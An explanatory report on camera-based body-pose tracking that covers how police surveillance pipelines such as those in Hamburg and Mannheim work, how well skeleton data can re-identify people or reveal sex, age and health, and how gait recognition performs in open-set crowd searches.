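# Camera-based body-pose and movement tracking: surveillance, behavioural profiling and privacy

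## How software turns video into a moving skeleton

Human pose estimation uses software to find the positions of a person's joints in a photograph or video. Each position, such as an elbow or ankle, is called a keypoint, and lines between neighbouring keypoints make a stick figure. The figures from successive frames form a skeleton sequence, which records how one person moved but not the images. Physiotherapists use these records to study how patients walk, and coaches use them to study how athletes run. German police have been testing them in public squares since 2018.

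Police cameras film people crossing Hansaplatz, a square in Hamburg. Software turns each person in the image into a stick figure and checks the figures' movements for hitting, kicking, pushing or a crowd of onlookers forming. Walking across the square triggers no alert, but if one figure swings an arm at another, the software alerts the guard room of the local police station, where officers look at the scene and decide whether it is dangerous. Euro Security's *Police work of the future* (2023) reproduces the city's announcement of the trial, which began that July with four cameras. By November 2025 the system also covered a second square, Hachmannplatz, according to the OECD's *AI Surveillance Cameras Detect Violent Incidents in Hamburg* (2025). The software comes from Fraunhofer IOSB, a German applied-research institute, which started a similar project with the Mannheim police in December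 2018 and describes it in *Intelligent video surveillance enhances safety and privacy*.

### From picture to joints

Several programs run between the camera and the alert, each working on the output of the one before it. Cormier's doctoral thesis, *Privacy Motivated Models for Deep Learning-based Human Action Recognition*, examined at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in November 2025, analyses each of these programs for surveillance video. Cormier worked closely with Fraunhofer IOSB and built on the design of the Mannheim and Hamburg systems, so the thesis is a fair guide to how such a system works, though not a specification of either.

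First, a detector draws a rectangle around every person in each frame. The detector is a neural network, a program that learns its task from labelled examples. A pose network then looks for keypoints such as the left elbow. Some pose networks output coordinates directly, but many others output heatmaps. A heatmap is a grid over the picture for one type of keypoint, and each cell holds a score for how likely the keypoint is to be there. The software takes the highest-scoring cell as the keypoint's position. To train such a network, people mark the true joints on many thousands of pictures, and each mark becomes a small patch of high scores on an ideal grid. *Sapiens2* (Khirodkar, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the calculation for a family of models from Meta. Training adds up the gap between the network's value Ĥ(u) and the ideal value H(u) at every point u of the grid, then adjusts the network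 to shrink the total.

The heatmap grid is usually coarser than the picture. If one cell covers four pixels, the best cell alone places the elbow only to within a few pixels, and a correction step has to use the neighbouring cells to locate it more precisely. The height of the heatmap's peak also serves as a measure of confidence, and the operator can tell the system to ignore any joint below a chosen level.

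When several people are in view, the software must also work out whose elbow is whose. Person-first ("top-down") methods avoid this problem by cutting out a rectangle around one person at a time and looking for a single skeleton inside it. They are accurate, but a rectangle that cuts off the feet spoils the skeleton, and the computation grows with every extra person. *FlyPose* (2026), which describes a system for pose estimation from the air, times detection and pose estimation separately on a small developer computer because the pose step was expected to slow down as more people appeared.

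Joints-first methods ("bottom-up") find every elbow, wrist and knee in the whole picture and then join them into people. The best-known way to join them is the part affinity field, a second set of grids in which each cell along a forearm holds an arrow pointing from elbow to wrist. The software links an elbow to a wrist when the arrows between them point from one to the other. Processing a crowd of fifty takes about as long as processing a crowd of five. Results are worse for distant people, who cover few pixels, and when bodies overlap the software may give one person another's arm. Cormier chose the person-first approach because it is accurate and leaves a rectangle around each person and a confidence value for each joint, which an auditor can check.

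### From joints to a labelled action

It is hard to tell what someone is doing from a single stick figure, so the software has to follow each person over time. A tracker links the rectangles from frame to frame and gives each person a number. The number only keeps that person's skeletons together; it is not a name. In Cormier's design, tracking happens before the pose step. When two people pass close to each other in a crowd, their numbers can swap, and each sequence then joins the start of one person's walk to the end of the other's.

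Keypoints in a flat picture also don't show depth. A forearm that looks short may point towards the camera or away from it, and both poses produce the same two dots. The usual solution is lifting, in which another network estimates the three-dimensional pose that best fits a sequence of flat skeletons. Cormier's version gives each joint's position relative to a central joint of the body, so it needs no calibrated camera and doesn't record where the person is on the square. It also penalises impossible bone lengths and joint angles. Other methods estimate depth directly from the picture, and some fit a complete mesh, a surface of small connected patches that follows the body's outline.

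The last program labels the movement. Many designs, including Cormier's, treat the skeleton as a graph, with joints as its points and bones as its connections. In each layer, the network combines each joint's numbers with those of its neighbours and with the same joint's numbers from earlier and later frames. After the last layer, it scores every action on a fixed list. This kind of labelling is behaviour detection. The system sends a notification when the score meets a preset condition, which may also include where the person is and how long they have been there.

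The network chooses from a fixed list of actions, and its training examples are unbalanced. Falls and fights are rare in the available recordings, which biases the network towards common actions, such as standing and walking. Data protection law makes the shortage worse, and according to Fraunhofer IOSB, there is practically no training footage of real incidents in public spaces. Cormier got around this by recording real people's movements, applying them to characters in the video game GTA V, and filming the characters as if from street cameras. Cormier also argues that training is a bigger privacy problem than the live system, because training needs large stores of skeletons together with clear pictures, while the live system discards images and poses after a few minutes.

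Errors at one stage affect the stages that follow. In Cormier's test images from a city street, the pose network swapped left and right limbs and detected human joints on pushchairs and bicycles. If the rectangle around a person is misplaced, the skeleton can lack ankles, the lifting step then fills in a stance that fits, and the classifier scores a movement the person never made. Accuracy also drops sharply when a person covers less than about 32 by 32 pixels, a common size at the far side of a public square.

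### From marker suits to a single photograph

For decades, recording a person's movements required their cooperation. In a gait laboratory, the patient wears reflective balls on the hips, knees and ankles and walks past a ring of typically five to twelve cameras that flash infrared light. The system computes each ball's position from the different camera angles. Film studios use the same method. In the 2010s, depth cameras such as Microsoft's Kinect, which measure the distance to each part of the scene, made these markers unnecessary, but they worked only at close range and mostly indoors.

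Ordinary cameras took over after two pieces of research. People could now be tracked without wearing special equipment, standing in a particular place or knowing about the camera. DeepPose, from Google in 2014, trained a deep neural network to output joint coordinates directly from a photograph. OpenPose, from Carnegie Mellon University in 2017, used part affinity fields to join up the skeletons of many people at once. Surveillance researchers soon adopted this work. *Part Affinity Field based Activity Recognition* (2020), from Fraunhofer IOSB and its partner laboratory in Karlsruhe, was intended for real-time surveillance.

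Current models extract far more detail from one image. The largest Sapiens2 model finds 308 keypoints per person, 243 on the face and 40 on the hands. Khirodkar and colleagues pretrained it on a billion images of people, filtered from about four billion, and then had annotators mark 100,000 of them by hand. On 11,000 test photographs, it scored 82.3 out of 100 on a standard measure of how closely predicted keypoints match hand-marked ones. Older models that the team retrained on the same keypoints scored between 48 and 70, and the best model from the previous Sapiens generation scored 78.

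That model needs nearly 16 trillion arithmetic operations to process one picture of one person, too many for a city with hundreds of cameras and modest computers. The smallest model in the family needs about a twelfth as many and still scores 76.9, so what a police force could afford to run is closer to the research frontier than the size of the largest models suggests. A bigger obstacle is how small people look in street footage. Every training image shows at least one person 384 pixels or more across, and people seldom appear that large on a street camera.

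*SAM 3D Body* (Yang, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026), another project from Meta, reconstructs a full three-dimensional mesh of the body, hands and feet from a single photograph. Once the estimated and true pelvis positions were aligned, its joint estimates were off by an average of 5.4 to 6.2 centimetres on three standard tests, compared with 8 to 12 for HMR 2.0, a 2023 method. Two of the three tests used recordings from outside the training data. Training on similar footage makes a large difference. On a collection showing athletes in close contact, the error was 5.4 centimetres when the collection was left out of training and 3.4 when it was included, so benchmark figures are a poor guide to accuracy in a place where the system has not been tested.

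Yang and colleagues also measured accuracy by type of picture, as the share of body keypoints that the model placed within a small tolerance, averaged over several tolerances. The model scored 91 per cent in its best category, everyday photographs of people of varied build. It scored 73 per cent from overhead, 71 per cent for overlapping people, 71 per cent for people lying down and 62 per cent when the picture cut off the lower body. These were large gains on earlier models, one of which scored only 51 per cent on people lying down. But behaviour detection relies most on poses that software recovers less accurately. A fight seen from a lamp post, for example, involves overlapping bodies, a steep angle and quite possibly somebody on the ground.

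### What the reduction keeps

Supporters of skeleton-based surveillance point to how much data it discards. Markus Müller of the Fraunhofer Society, quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *AI-powered surveillance*, imagines police watching live footage in which everyone appears as a stick figure. *Anonymization for Skeleton Action Recognition* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) represents a skeleton sequence as T × D × 3 numbers, for T frames, D joints and three coordinates per joint. In *NTU RGB+D* (Shahroudy, Liu and colleagues, 2016), a much-used collection of 56,880 clips of 40 volunteers, D is 25. At an assumed 30 frames a second, one person produces 25 × 3 × 30 = 2,250 numbers a second. The colour video from the same sensor has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels per frame with three colour values each, or about 187 million numbers a second, 83,000 times as many.

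That ratio overstates the practical saving, because cameras normally transmit compressed video rather than raw colour values. A compressed full-HD stream might run at 4 megabits, or 500,000 bytes, a second. The skeleton, at four bytes a number, takes 9,000 bytes a second, about 55 times less. Small files can help privacy, but they also make records of movement cheap to keep and quick to search. An hour of one person's movement fits into about 32 megabytes, and Fraunhofer IOSB's *AktiMeter*, a tool for monitoring drivers inside cars, already offers search by body pose.

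Standards also differ considerably in how many keypoints they use and how much of the face their "skeleton" includes.

| Keypoint set | Keypoints | On the face | Numbers per second at 30 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, common in real-time systems | 17 | 5 (nose, eyes, ears) | 1,020 (flat) |
| Kinect joints in NTU RGB+D | 25 | none | 2,250 (3D) |
| COCO-WholeBody | 133 | 68 | 7,980 (flat) |
| Sapiens2 | 308 | 243 | 18,480 (flat) |

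The 17-point set is the one in *ER-Pose* (2026), a recent real-time design, and the 133-point set appears in *CIGPose* (2026).

Even a plain 25-joint skeleton contains body measurements, such as the length of a thigh. Suppose that in one frame the left hip is at (0.10, 0.92, 3.00) and the left knee at (0.12, 0.50, 2.92), in metres. The distance between them is √(0.02² + 0.42² + 0.08²), or 0.43 metres. A moment later, the person has walked forward and swung the leg, so the hip is at (0.10, 0.92, 2.60) and the knee at (0.12, 0.56, 2.37). The distance is √(0.02² + 0.36² + 0.23²), again 0.43 metres. The coordinates change as the person moves, but the thigh stays the same length, and that length can be calculated from every frame whether or not anyone intended to measure it.

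Adults' thigh lengths mostly differ by a few centimetres, about the size of the error at each joint, so a single frame is little use for telling people apart. Ten seconds of walking, filmed at 30 frames per second, gives 300 estimates of the same thigh. Averaging them reduces the errors that vary from frame to frame but not any constant bias from the camera angle. With a single camera, it is also hard to tell a short person nearby from a tall one further away, so proportions, such as thigh to shin or legs to trunk, are more reliable than lengths. SAM 3D Body estimates the soft shape of the body as well as its bone structure, and outputs the two as separate sets of numbers.

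The skeleton also shows walking rhythm. In video shot at 30 frames a second, a person whose left and right feet land 16 frames apart is taking about 112 steps a minute. The angles between the spine, neck and shoulders show posture, and a limp or an arm that does not swing is also visible. The plain skeleton leaves out the face, skin and clothes. It also leaves out whatever the person is holding, so a raised hand holding a phone can produce the same figure as one holding a knife.

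How much information is actually lost depends on the rest of the system. The camera still records the full picture, and in Mannheim ordinary recordings ran alongside the skeleton software and were stored for 72 hours. An operator can also add back what the skeleton leaves out. Cormier's own pose network has an extra output for clothing and other visible attributes, so that an alert can include a description of the suspect, and the Sapiens2 models can estimate skin tone with the same base network that finds the joints.

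Pose skeletons can be used to identify people. A classifier that Moon and colleagues trained on skeleton sequences alone picked the right person out of 40 about 80 per cent of the time. Cormier, working with Fraunhofer IOSB, writes that pose skeletons are not inherently anonymous, although the institute describes the data in AktiMeter as "anonymous skeletal data".

### One output, several uses

A technology is dual-use if it serves both accepted and harmful ends. The term usually refers to goods with civilian and military uses, but in pose estimation the distinction is between uses that help the person in the picture and uses that watch, identify or sort people who have not agreed to it. Pose estimation is unusual because these uses differ only late in the pipeline. Software in a rehabilitation clinic and on a police server detects people, locates their keypoints, tracks them and estimates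 their 3D positions in the same way, and only the last classifier and the people who receive its output differ.

The same movement-recognition software can be used for care or surveillance. The 60 actions in the NTU RGB+D dataset include nine that Shahroudy and colleagues class as health-related, such as staggering and falling down, and eleven between two people, such as punching, kicking and hugging. A network trained to detect staggering could alert a nurse to a patient, or a guard to a customer who looks drunk. Besides its police projects and driver monitor, Fraunhofer IOSB proposes in *Better data protection with smart video analysis* that hospital corridor cameras could show abstract figures in place of patients. Research on body pose also overlaps with research on identifying people. *Human-Centric Intelligence in the Era of Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, lists Sapiens2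 in the same table as SapiensID, a model that recognises individuals. Meta has released SAM 3D Body as open source, so anyone can download it.

Hospitals and police can both use movement tracking well or badly. An alert on Hansaplatz can bring help to somebody under attack, while a camera that follows a care-home resident's every movement can be oppressive even if its purpose is kind.

Critics tend to raise worries about biometric identification, biometric categorisation and behavioural detection together, but these rest on different capabilities, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. *Study on Biometric Recognition and Behavioural Detection* (Pingen, 2021) summarises a study for the European Parliament that lists the three techniques separately.

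One worry is that the software could be used to recognise people. Gait recognition identifies people by the way they walk, and re-identification links a new recording to someone filmed before, whether or not their name is known. Both need an earlier recording for comparison. Hamburg promised in its announcement that the system would not store the data the software generates. If the police keep to that, the system will have no stored skeletons to use in a later comparison.

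A network can also be trained to infer a person's sex, age, health or mood from their skeleton. This attribute inference requires labelled recordings of other people but no earlier recording of the person, so deleting the skeletons a second later does not prevent it. The Hamburg police said that their software does not determine age, gender or ethnicity. That describes how they have set up the system, and it could change if another classifier were used on the same skeletons.

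The remaining worry is that the system judges what people are doing. This applies even to people it will never recognise and about whom it infers nothing else, and promises about data storage don't resolve it, because judging behaviour is the system's purpose. Cormier, citing the scholar Schabacher, accepts that "aggression" and "suspicious behavior" have no universal meaning and that institutions define them. In a trained classifier, the people who chose and labelled the example clips set the definition.

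## Experiments on recognising people by how they move

Psychologists showed that a few moving points can identify a person long before software could find those points in a video. In 1973 the Swedish psychologist Gunnar Johansson put lights or reflective patches on the main joints of actors in dark clothes and filmed them so that only the bright spots were visible. A still frame looked like randomly scattered dots, but when the film ran, viewers quickly saw a person walking, running or dancing. Ten to twelve spots were enough.

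In 1977 James Cutting and Lynn Kozlowski, two psychologists in the United States, used the same method to test whether viewers could identify a walker. They filmed six people who knew one another, with reflective tape on their joints, and later showed the films to members of the group. The viewers named the right walker 38 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. The dots therefore helped viewers identify the walkers, but most of their answers were wrong, even though they were choosing among only six friends.

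### Forty volunteers in a laboratory

In 2021, Moon and colleagues tested a classifier on the NTU RGB+D clips, all filmed indoors. It picked the right person out of 40 about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for random guessing. The right person was among its top five guesses 97 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guessing. The team also trained a classifier to predict a person's sex.

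*Adversary-Guided Motion Retargeting for Skeleton Anonymization* (2024) calls the work of Moon and colleagues the first study of privacy attacks on skeleton data. Other researchers had already identified people from Kinect skeletons, but Moon and colleagues treated this as a privacy leak in a kind of dataset that the field regarded as a safer alternative to video.

The 80 per cent figure probably makes the method look better than it is. This was a closed-set test, so the person sought was always one of the 40 the network had learned. Although the training and test clips came from different cameras, Shahroudy and colleagues filmed every performance with three cameras at once, from three angles. When the network was tested on a clip of a volunteer drinking, it had usually trained on the same drink filmed from another side, and it may partly have recognised the performance instead of the person.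 The height and distance of the cameras also changed between 17 set-ups. If each volunteer appeared in only a few of them, the network could have used traces of the set-up to help identify the person.

Carr, Che and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, repeated the 40-person test with other networks and the same kind of camera split. Three networks scored between 73 and 76 per cent, and a fourth, designed to recognise people by their walk, scored 55 per cent. The result therefore doesn't depend on one team's software, but the repeat uses the same recordings and so has the same weakness. A fairer test would film the volunteers again on another day.

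### Matching two clips of a stranger

A classifier of this kind can only name people it was trained on. *Linkage Attack on Skeleton-based Motion Visualization* (Carr, Lu and Xu, 2023) describes a program without this limit, which decides whether two skeleton clips show the same person. Someone could use it to compare an anonymous clip with a skeleton extracted from a named person's public video.

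The program has two encoders, which each process one clip. Each encoder takes the position of every joint and its change since the previous frame, combines the joints within each frame, then combines the frames into a short list of numbers. A final network compares the two lists. The team trained the program on 32,000 pairs of clips of the original 40 volunteers, half showing the same person twice and half showing two different people. The test used 52,800 such pairs from 66 volunteers whose clips were not used in training.

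The program accepted 81 per cent of the same-person pairs, and 68 per cent of all the pairs it accepted showed the same person. If the test had equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs, the program also accepted about 38 per cent of the different-person pairs. Its F1 score, which combines the two published rates, was 0.74. A program that accepted every pair would score 0.67 on such a test.

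This is evidence that skeleton data can link different clips of the same stranger, since the program could not have memorised the people in the test. The link is weak, though, and comparing one clip with clips of 1,000 other people would produce around 380 false matches.

Carr, Lu and Xu think the program relies more on body proportions than on movement, because it could no longer tell people apart after the researchers transferred everyone's movements to a skeleton of average build. This evidence is weak, because the transfer may have made the clips unreadable to any network. It also cut the accuracy of action recognition from 94 per cent to about 3 per cent.

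### A hundred seconds in a headset

A study of virtual reality, which Carr and colleagues cite in *MIRAGE*, suggests that movement can still tell people apart in groups much larger than forty. Software picked the right person from 55,541 users with 94 per cent accuracy, using 100 seconds of motion.

These data came from headsets and hand controllers, not cameras. The devices tracked only the head and the two hands, but much more precisely than software can estimate joints from street video. The users were also all playing the same game, Beat Saber, in which players slice oncoming blocks to music, so the software was comparing similar movements. With only ten seconds of motion, accuracy fell to 73 per cent.

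The study shows how much identifying information movement can contain when the sensor is good and the recording is long. It does not give an accuracy figure for cameras, which may see a pedestrian for only a few seconds, partly hidden and doing whatever they are doing at the time. The headset test was also closed-set, with earlier recordings of every user on file.

### How software recognises a walk

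Gait recognition compares only walking, which avoids the problem of comparing unlike actions. Most systems work from silhouettes. The software separates the walker from the background, makes the walker white and everything else black, and shrinks each frame to a small picture, typically 64 by 64 pixels. A neural network condenses the sequence into one set of features and divides it into horizontal strips, so that the head, trunk and legs are represented separately. The output is a list of numbers that serves as a kind of signature.

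During training, the network learns to produce similar signatures for clips of the same person and dissimilar signatures for clips of different people. To identify someone, an operator first stores a signature for each person on a list. The software then computes a signature for the new clip and finds the nearest one on the list. Researchers usually report rank-1 accuracy, the share of searches in which the nearest signature belongs to the right person.

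A silhouette's outline shows a person's build, hair, coat and bag as well as their movement. The inside of the figure is uniformly white, so the network learns little from it. "Gait recognition" is a slightly misleading name for recognition from silhouettes, because a system can score well by recognising a person's shape.

Skeleton methods start from the keypoints, often the 17-point COCO set. One approach treats the joints as a graph, as Cormier's action classifier does. Another, SkeletonGait, draws each joint as a blurred spot on a small image and feeds the images to a type of network normally used for silhouettes. *DPAGait* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which gathers results for dozens of methods, reports that the graph method GaitGraph2 reached 33.5 per cent on GREW, a large collection of outdoor footage, while SkeletonGait reached 77.4 per cent.

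### Accuracy outdoors

On indoor recordings, silhouette methods are close to solving the task as researchers have set it. *Watch Where You Move* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 95.5 per cent on CASIA-B, an older indoor collection, across people walking normally, with a bag and in different clothes. Outdoor and surveillance-style collections are harder. The table shows rank-1 accuracy, in per cent, for a leading silhouette method, a leading skeleton method and a related method that uses both, from results that Lin and colleagues collected.

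| Collection | People | Silhouettes (DeepGaitV2) | Skeletons (SkeletonGait) | Both (SkeletonGait++) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GREW | 26,000 | 77.7 | 77.4 | 85.8 |
| Gait3D | 4,000 | 74.4 | 38.1 | 77.6 |
| SUSTech1K | 1,050 | 77.4 | 50.1 | 81.3 |
| CCPG | 200 | 83.3 | 50.9 | 83.7 |

Newer silhouette methods do somewhat better. *Gait Recognition via Collaborating Discriminative and Generative Diffusion Models* (2025) reaches 81.2 per cent on GREW and 78.3 per cent on Gait3D. A method that adds labelled body parts to the outline reaches about 85 per cent on Gait3D.

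Lin and colleagues say skeletons do worse because they leave out information, chiefly the shape of the body. That can't be the whole explanation, because skeletons also lack body shape on GREW, where the two methods tie. Part of the gap may come from how well software can find the joints in a particular set of videos. A police force or shop that stores only skeletons is keeping the kind of data that identified people less reliably than silhouettes did on three of these four collections, and about as well on the largest.

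Richer body models are already closing the gap. DPGait, which adds points on the body's surface to the usual keypoints, scored 85.8 per cent on SUSTech1K and 92.7 on CCPG, ahead of both silhouettes and plain skeletons. Software such as SAM 3D Body produces the kind of detail these methods need. An operator who promises to keep "only the pose" may therefore be offering much more or much less privacy, depending on the pose model used.

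Clothing and light make a large difference to how well people can be recognised by their walk. Each walk in the SUSTech1K dataset is labelled with the conditions under which it was filmed, so the same methods can be compared across conditions.

| Condition in SUSTech1K | Silhouettes (DeepGaitV2) | Skeletons (SkeletonGait) | Keypoints and body surface (DPGait) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal walking | 83.5 | 55.0 | 90.3 |
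| Carrying a bag | 79.5 | 51.0 | 85.7 |
| Holding an umbrella | 79.1 | 42.3 | 83.7 |
| Changed clothes | 46.3 | 24.7 | 64.3 |
| Night | 27.3 | 43.9 | 63.1 |

A change of clothes cut the skeleton method's accuracy by more than half, a steeper proportional fall than the silhouette method's, possibly because loose clothes also hide the joints from the pose network. This gives little support to researchers' common argument for skeletons, that joints stay the same under a different coat. Skeletons held up better at night, when software struggles to extract a clean outline from a dark picture. *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* (2026) raises the changed-clothes figure to 64.8 per cent, so about a third of searches still fail even when the right person is certain to be on the list.

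All of these figures come from networks trained and tested on footage from the same collection. Lin and colleagues also tested their system, DPAGait, on collections it had never seen. It scored 81.6 per cent on Gait3D after training on Gait3D, 28.8 after training on CCPG and 26.3 after training on SUSTech1K. DPGait, the surface-point method, scored 85.8 per cent on SUSTech1K after training on that collection, but 14.3 after training on CCPG. A city that used such a system in its own squares would also be applying it to unfamiliar footage, unless it first trained it on labelled recordings of people walking there.

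After training only on Gait3D, with no footage from the test site, DPAGait recognised 83.8 per cent of people in CCPG when the recordings differed by a bag, but only 15.0 per cent when people had changed all their clothes. Following somebody from one camera to the next during an afternoon therefore looks feasible even at a new site, at least among the 200 or fewer people in this collection. Finding the same person a week later in a different outfit mostly doesn't work. For a protester or a shopper, being followed for an afternoon may be the more serious worry.

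### Identification from hundreds of metres

Governments are interested in gait because it may identify people whose faces are too small to recognise. The best-documented programme is BRIAR (Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range), which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started in November 2021 and planned to run for 48 months. IARPA's *BRIAR* (2025), the programme's summary sheet, describes software meant to recognise people from 300 metres or more, through heat shimmer, and from watchtowers and drones. Its intended uses include counterterrorism, border security and protecting military forces. By mid-2025 two teams remained, at Michigan State University and the company Systems & Technology Research.

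The Michigan State system, FarSight, combines face, gait and body shape. Liu, Chimitt and colleagues (2025), in *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range*, tested it on volunteers whom BRIAR had filmed outdoors, from up to a kilometre away and at camera angles of up to 50 degrees. The system compared each clip with a list of roughly 880 people, including the person in the clip and hundreds of distractors. BRIAR had enrolled its volunteers indoors, with good-quality pictures and videos from several viewpoints.

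Using gait alone, FarSight placed the right person among its top 20 candidates for 91 per cent of clips with no usable face and 93 per cent of clips with a visible one. Picking 20 names at random would succeed about 2 per cent of the time. The previous version, a couple of years earlier, reached 49 per cent. When the face was hidden, adding face and body shape to gait raised the figure only from 90.6 to 91.0 per cent.

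That module runs a large general-purpose vision model on the colour footage rather than on skeletons, so it could pick up build and clothing as well as the walk. The result therefore supports a claim about recognising whole bodies at long range, but gives little evidence of what an operator could do with stored skeletons.

Other research on long-range footage is less encouraging. *Expanding on the BRIAR Dataset*, a paper on the programme's recordings, says that recognition technology "still suffers greatly" at extreme distances or from cameras on buildings and drones. The survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) notes that identifying people in aerial footage is very hard even for humans. New systems will continue to use the recordings after the programme ends. A paper describing six BRIAR collections appeared in the proceedings of CVF's *CVPR 2026 Biometrics Workshop* in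 June 2026, and the Michigan State team has opened its own recordings of 452 people to outside researchers.

### Searching a crowd

Most people who walk past a street camera are not on any watchlist. A closed-set test does not reflect this, because the person filmed is always enrolled and the software only has to rank the enrolled people. In an open-set test, the person may not be enrolled, so the software has to decide whether to report a match. It reports one only if the similarity between the new signature and a stored one exceeds a threshold. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more of the people sought.

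Liu and colleagues report both kinds of test for their FarSight system. Its gait module put more than 90 per cent of enrolled people in its top 20. But when they set the threshold so that 1 per cent of searches for people who were not enrolled produced a false match, gait alone missed 76 to 78 per cent of the enrolled people. With face, gait and body shape combined, FarSight missed 45 per cent when the face was visible and 69 per cent when it was not.

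Suppose a camera system with that 1 per cent false-match rate checks 100,000 passers-by, ten of whom are on a list of wanted people. Officers would have about 1,000 false alerts to look into from the other 99,990. If the system caught 24 per cent of the wanted people, as FarSight's gait module did at best, it would correctly flag two or three of the ten. Using the combined system on clear footage, with a catch rate of 55 per cent, would raise that to five or six, but the number of false alerts would stay the same.

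The number of false alerts depends on whether the error rate is for a search of the whole list or for a single comparison between two people. In this example, 1 per cent is the chance that a passer-by triggers a false match against the whole list. Suppliers and researchers also quote rates per comparison, which can make a system seem far more accurate than it is when searching a long list. With a rate of 0.1 per cent per comparison and a list of 500 names, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent, if the errors are independent. In the crowd of 100,000, roughly 39,000 people would set off an alert.

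An operator can reduce false alerts by raising the threshold. Cutting wrong matches from 1,000 to ten in 100,000 would mean lowering the false-match rate from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, and FarSight's gait module would then miss more than three quarters of the people sought. Face recognition uses a better signal and can produce far fewer false matches. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that police scanned more than 500,000 faces in a trial on London's railways and had one false match. A rate of 1 per cent would have produced more than 5,000. The trial cost £320,000, and face recognition led directly to no arrests. The count of false matches also doesn't show how many wanted people the system missed.

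No published gait result comes near one false match in half a million searches. On this evidence, live gait searches of a crowd would mostly waste police time and bother innocent people. Gait data are more useful to an investigator who already has a short list. The Hitavada's *Walking style analysis helps cops nab attacker* (2026) describes such a case in India, where police arrested a man over an attack on an 82-year-old woman in October 2026. They said they had identified him by his walking style in footage from more than 80 cameras and had also used AI tools, so it is unclear whether software or an officer compared the walks.

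A short list of suspects reduces the number of false matches but doesn't remove the open-set problem. If the attacker is not on the list, one of the suspects will still walk more like the person in the footage than the others do. A closed-set accuracy of 80 or 90 per cent doesn't help a court assess that possibility, because in closed-set tests the person in the footage is always on the list.

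## Experiments on inferring sex, health, emotion and intent from movement

An operator can sort people by inferred traits such as sex or health without identifying them. The evidence for such inference is fairly good for sex and very weak for deception, and much of the difference comes from how the data are labelled. Researchers can record a volunteer's sex or diagnosis at sign-up, but they have no such record of feelings or intentions, so experiments on emotion and deception use substitute labels.

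### Sex

Moon and colleagues, whose networks identified individuals in a group of 40 by their skeletons, also tested whether networks could tell a person's sex. They used ETRI-activity3D, for which eight Kinect sensors filmed 100 volunteers doing everyday things such as wiping their face with a towel. Half the volunteers were in their twenties and half were between 64 and 88. The team tested the networks only on volunteers left out of training. Three networks averaged 87 per cent accuracy.

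How impressive the 87 per cent score is depends on the mix of men and women in the test. Moon and colleagues compare it with 50 per cent for random guessing, but they don't give the numbers of men and women tested. The full collection has 58 women and 42 men. If the test group had the same mix, software that always answered "woman" would score 58 per cent. The average could also hide a difference in accuracy between the sexes. With that mix, a network that was right about 95 per cent of the women's clips and 76 per cent of the men's would also score 87 per cent. And because 33 of the 50 older volunteers were women, a network could gain a little accuracy by treating signs of age as signs of being female.

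Even compared with 58 per cent, 87 per cent is a clear improvement, and the networks can't have memorised the people in the test. But if everyone contributed a similar number of clips, the 34,025 test clips came from only about 33 people, so one volunteer could change the result by three percentage points.

Kinect skeletons show a person's true size, which helps separate men from women. Aramrat, Mallinson and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Gait Assessment Using Machine Learning to Classify Age and Sex*, got a similar result from ordinary tablet cameras. They filmed 155 people in Thailand and India walking five or six metres in their own clothes. Google's MediaPipe software located 33 keypoints in each frame, and the team computed 109 measurements from one gait cycle, such as a joint's average angle and how much it varied. The software failed on ten videos, mostly because it placed joints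 on things that were not people.

For the remaining 145 people, the best classifiers reached an AUC (area under the curve) of about 0.90. This is the chance that the software gives a randomly chosen woman a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen man. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Women made up 65 per cent of the group. The software recognised them more reliably than men, and its five worst errors all involved men.

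Two teams, using different cameras in different countries, found that software can infer sex fairly well from skeletons when the whole body is in clear view at close range. Neither tested the small, partly hidden figures that street cameras record. Passers-by can usually guess a person's sex too, but software can sort thousands of people without anyone looking at them.

### Age and build

Age was harder to infer. Aramrat and colleagues tried only to classify people as over or under 65, and their classifiers reached an AUC of 0.70 to 0.74. Nine of the ten worst errors were people aged 65 or over. This was difficult partly because the cutoff fell in the middle of a fairly old group, and people of 62 and 68 walk much alike. Aramrat and colleagues cite an earlier study of 48 women that separated those aged 21 to 30 from those aged 55 to 70 with more than 95 per cent accuracy, but it used reflective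 markers and eight infrared cameras. Telling young adults from old ones looks feasible, at least with laboratory equipment, but estimating someone's age to within a few years from a tablet video does not, on this evidence.

Body measurements require less guesswork if the software knows the scale of the picture. Aramrat and colleagues set the scale by placing an object of known size beside the path, a one-metre tape in Thailand and a traffic cone in India. A fixed camera could use a doorway or a kerb in the same way. The team didn't try to predict height or weight, but its classifiers worked slightly differently for heavier and lighter people, so build affected the measurements.

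### Parkinson's disease and other conditions

Parkinson's disease impairs walking, and drugs or electrical stimulation of the brain can relieve the symptoms. *Computer vision-derived gait-state tracking of acute treatment response in Parkinson’s disease* (Lange, Adaçay and colleagues, 2026) compared each of 53 patients with and without treatment, using ordinary single-camera video. Software converted each video into a moving three-dimensional body model, from which the team computed 168 measurements. A classifier separated the untreated recordings from the fully treated ones with an AUC of 0.88.

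The team then applied the classifier, unchanged, to 3,591 walks by 266 people at eight sites on three continents. Its score changed with medication in both datasets that recorded medication, and it tracked doctors' gait ratings in the four that included them. The classifier also worked on 21 patients recruited afterwards. Few studies in this field include such thorough tests on outside data.

One of the headline comparisons overstates the software's advantage over doctors. The software's score showed improvement after medication in all 28 before-and-after pairs, while the doctors' five-level gait rating did so in 68 per cent. A finely graded score almost always changes a little, and by chance about half of those changes will be towards improvement. Lange and colleagues report that the two methods detect improvement equally often when only changes larger than the measurement error are counted.

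This classifier learned from patients' treated and untreated walks, so its results don't measure how well it would detect Parkinson's in a stranger. They do suggest that repeated video can show how well a known patient's treatment is working on a given day, which would be useful to a neurologist and might also be useful to an employer with a corridor camera.

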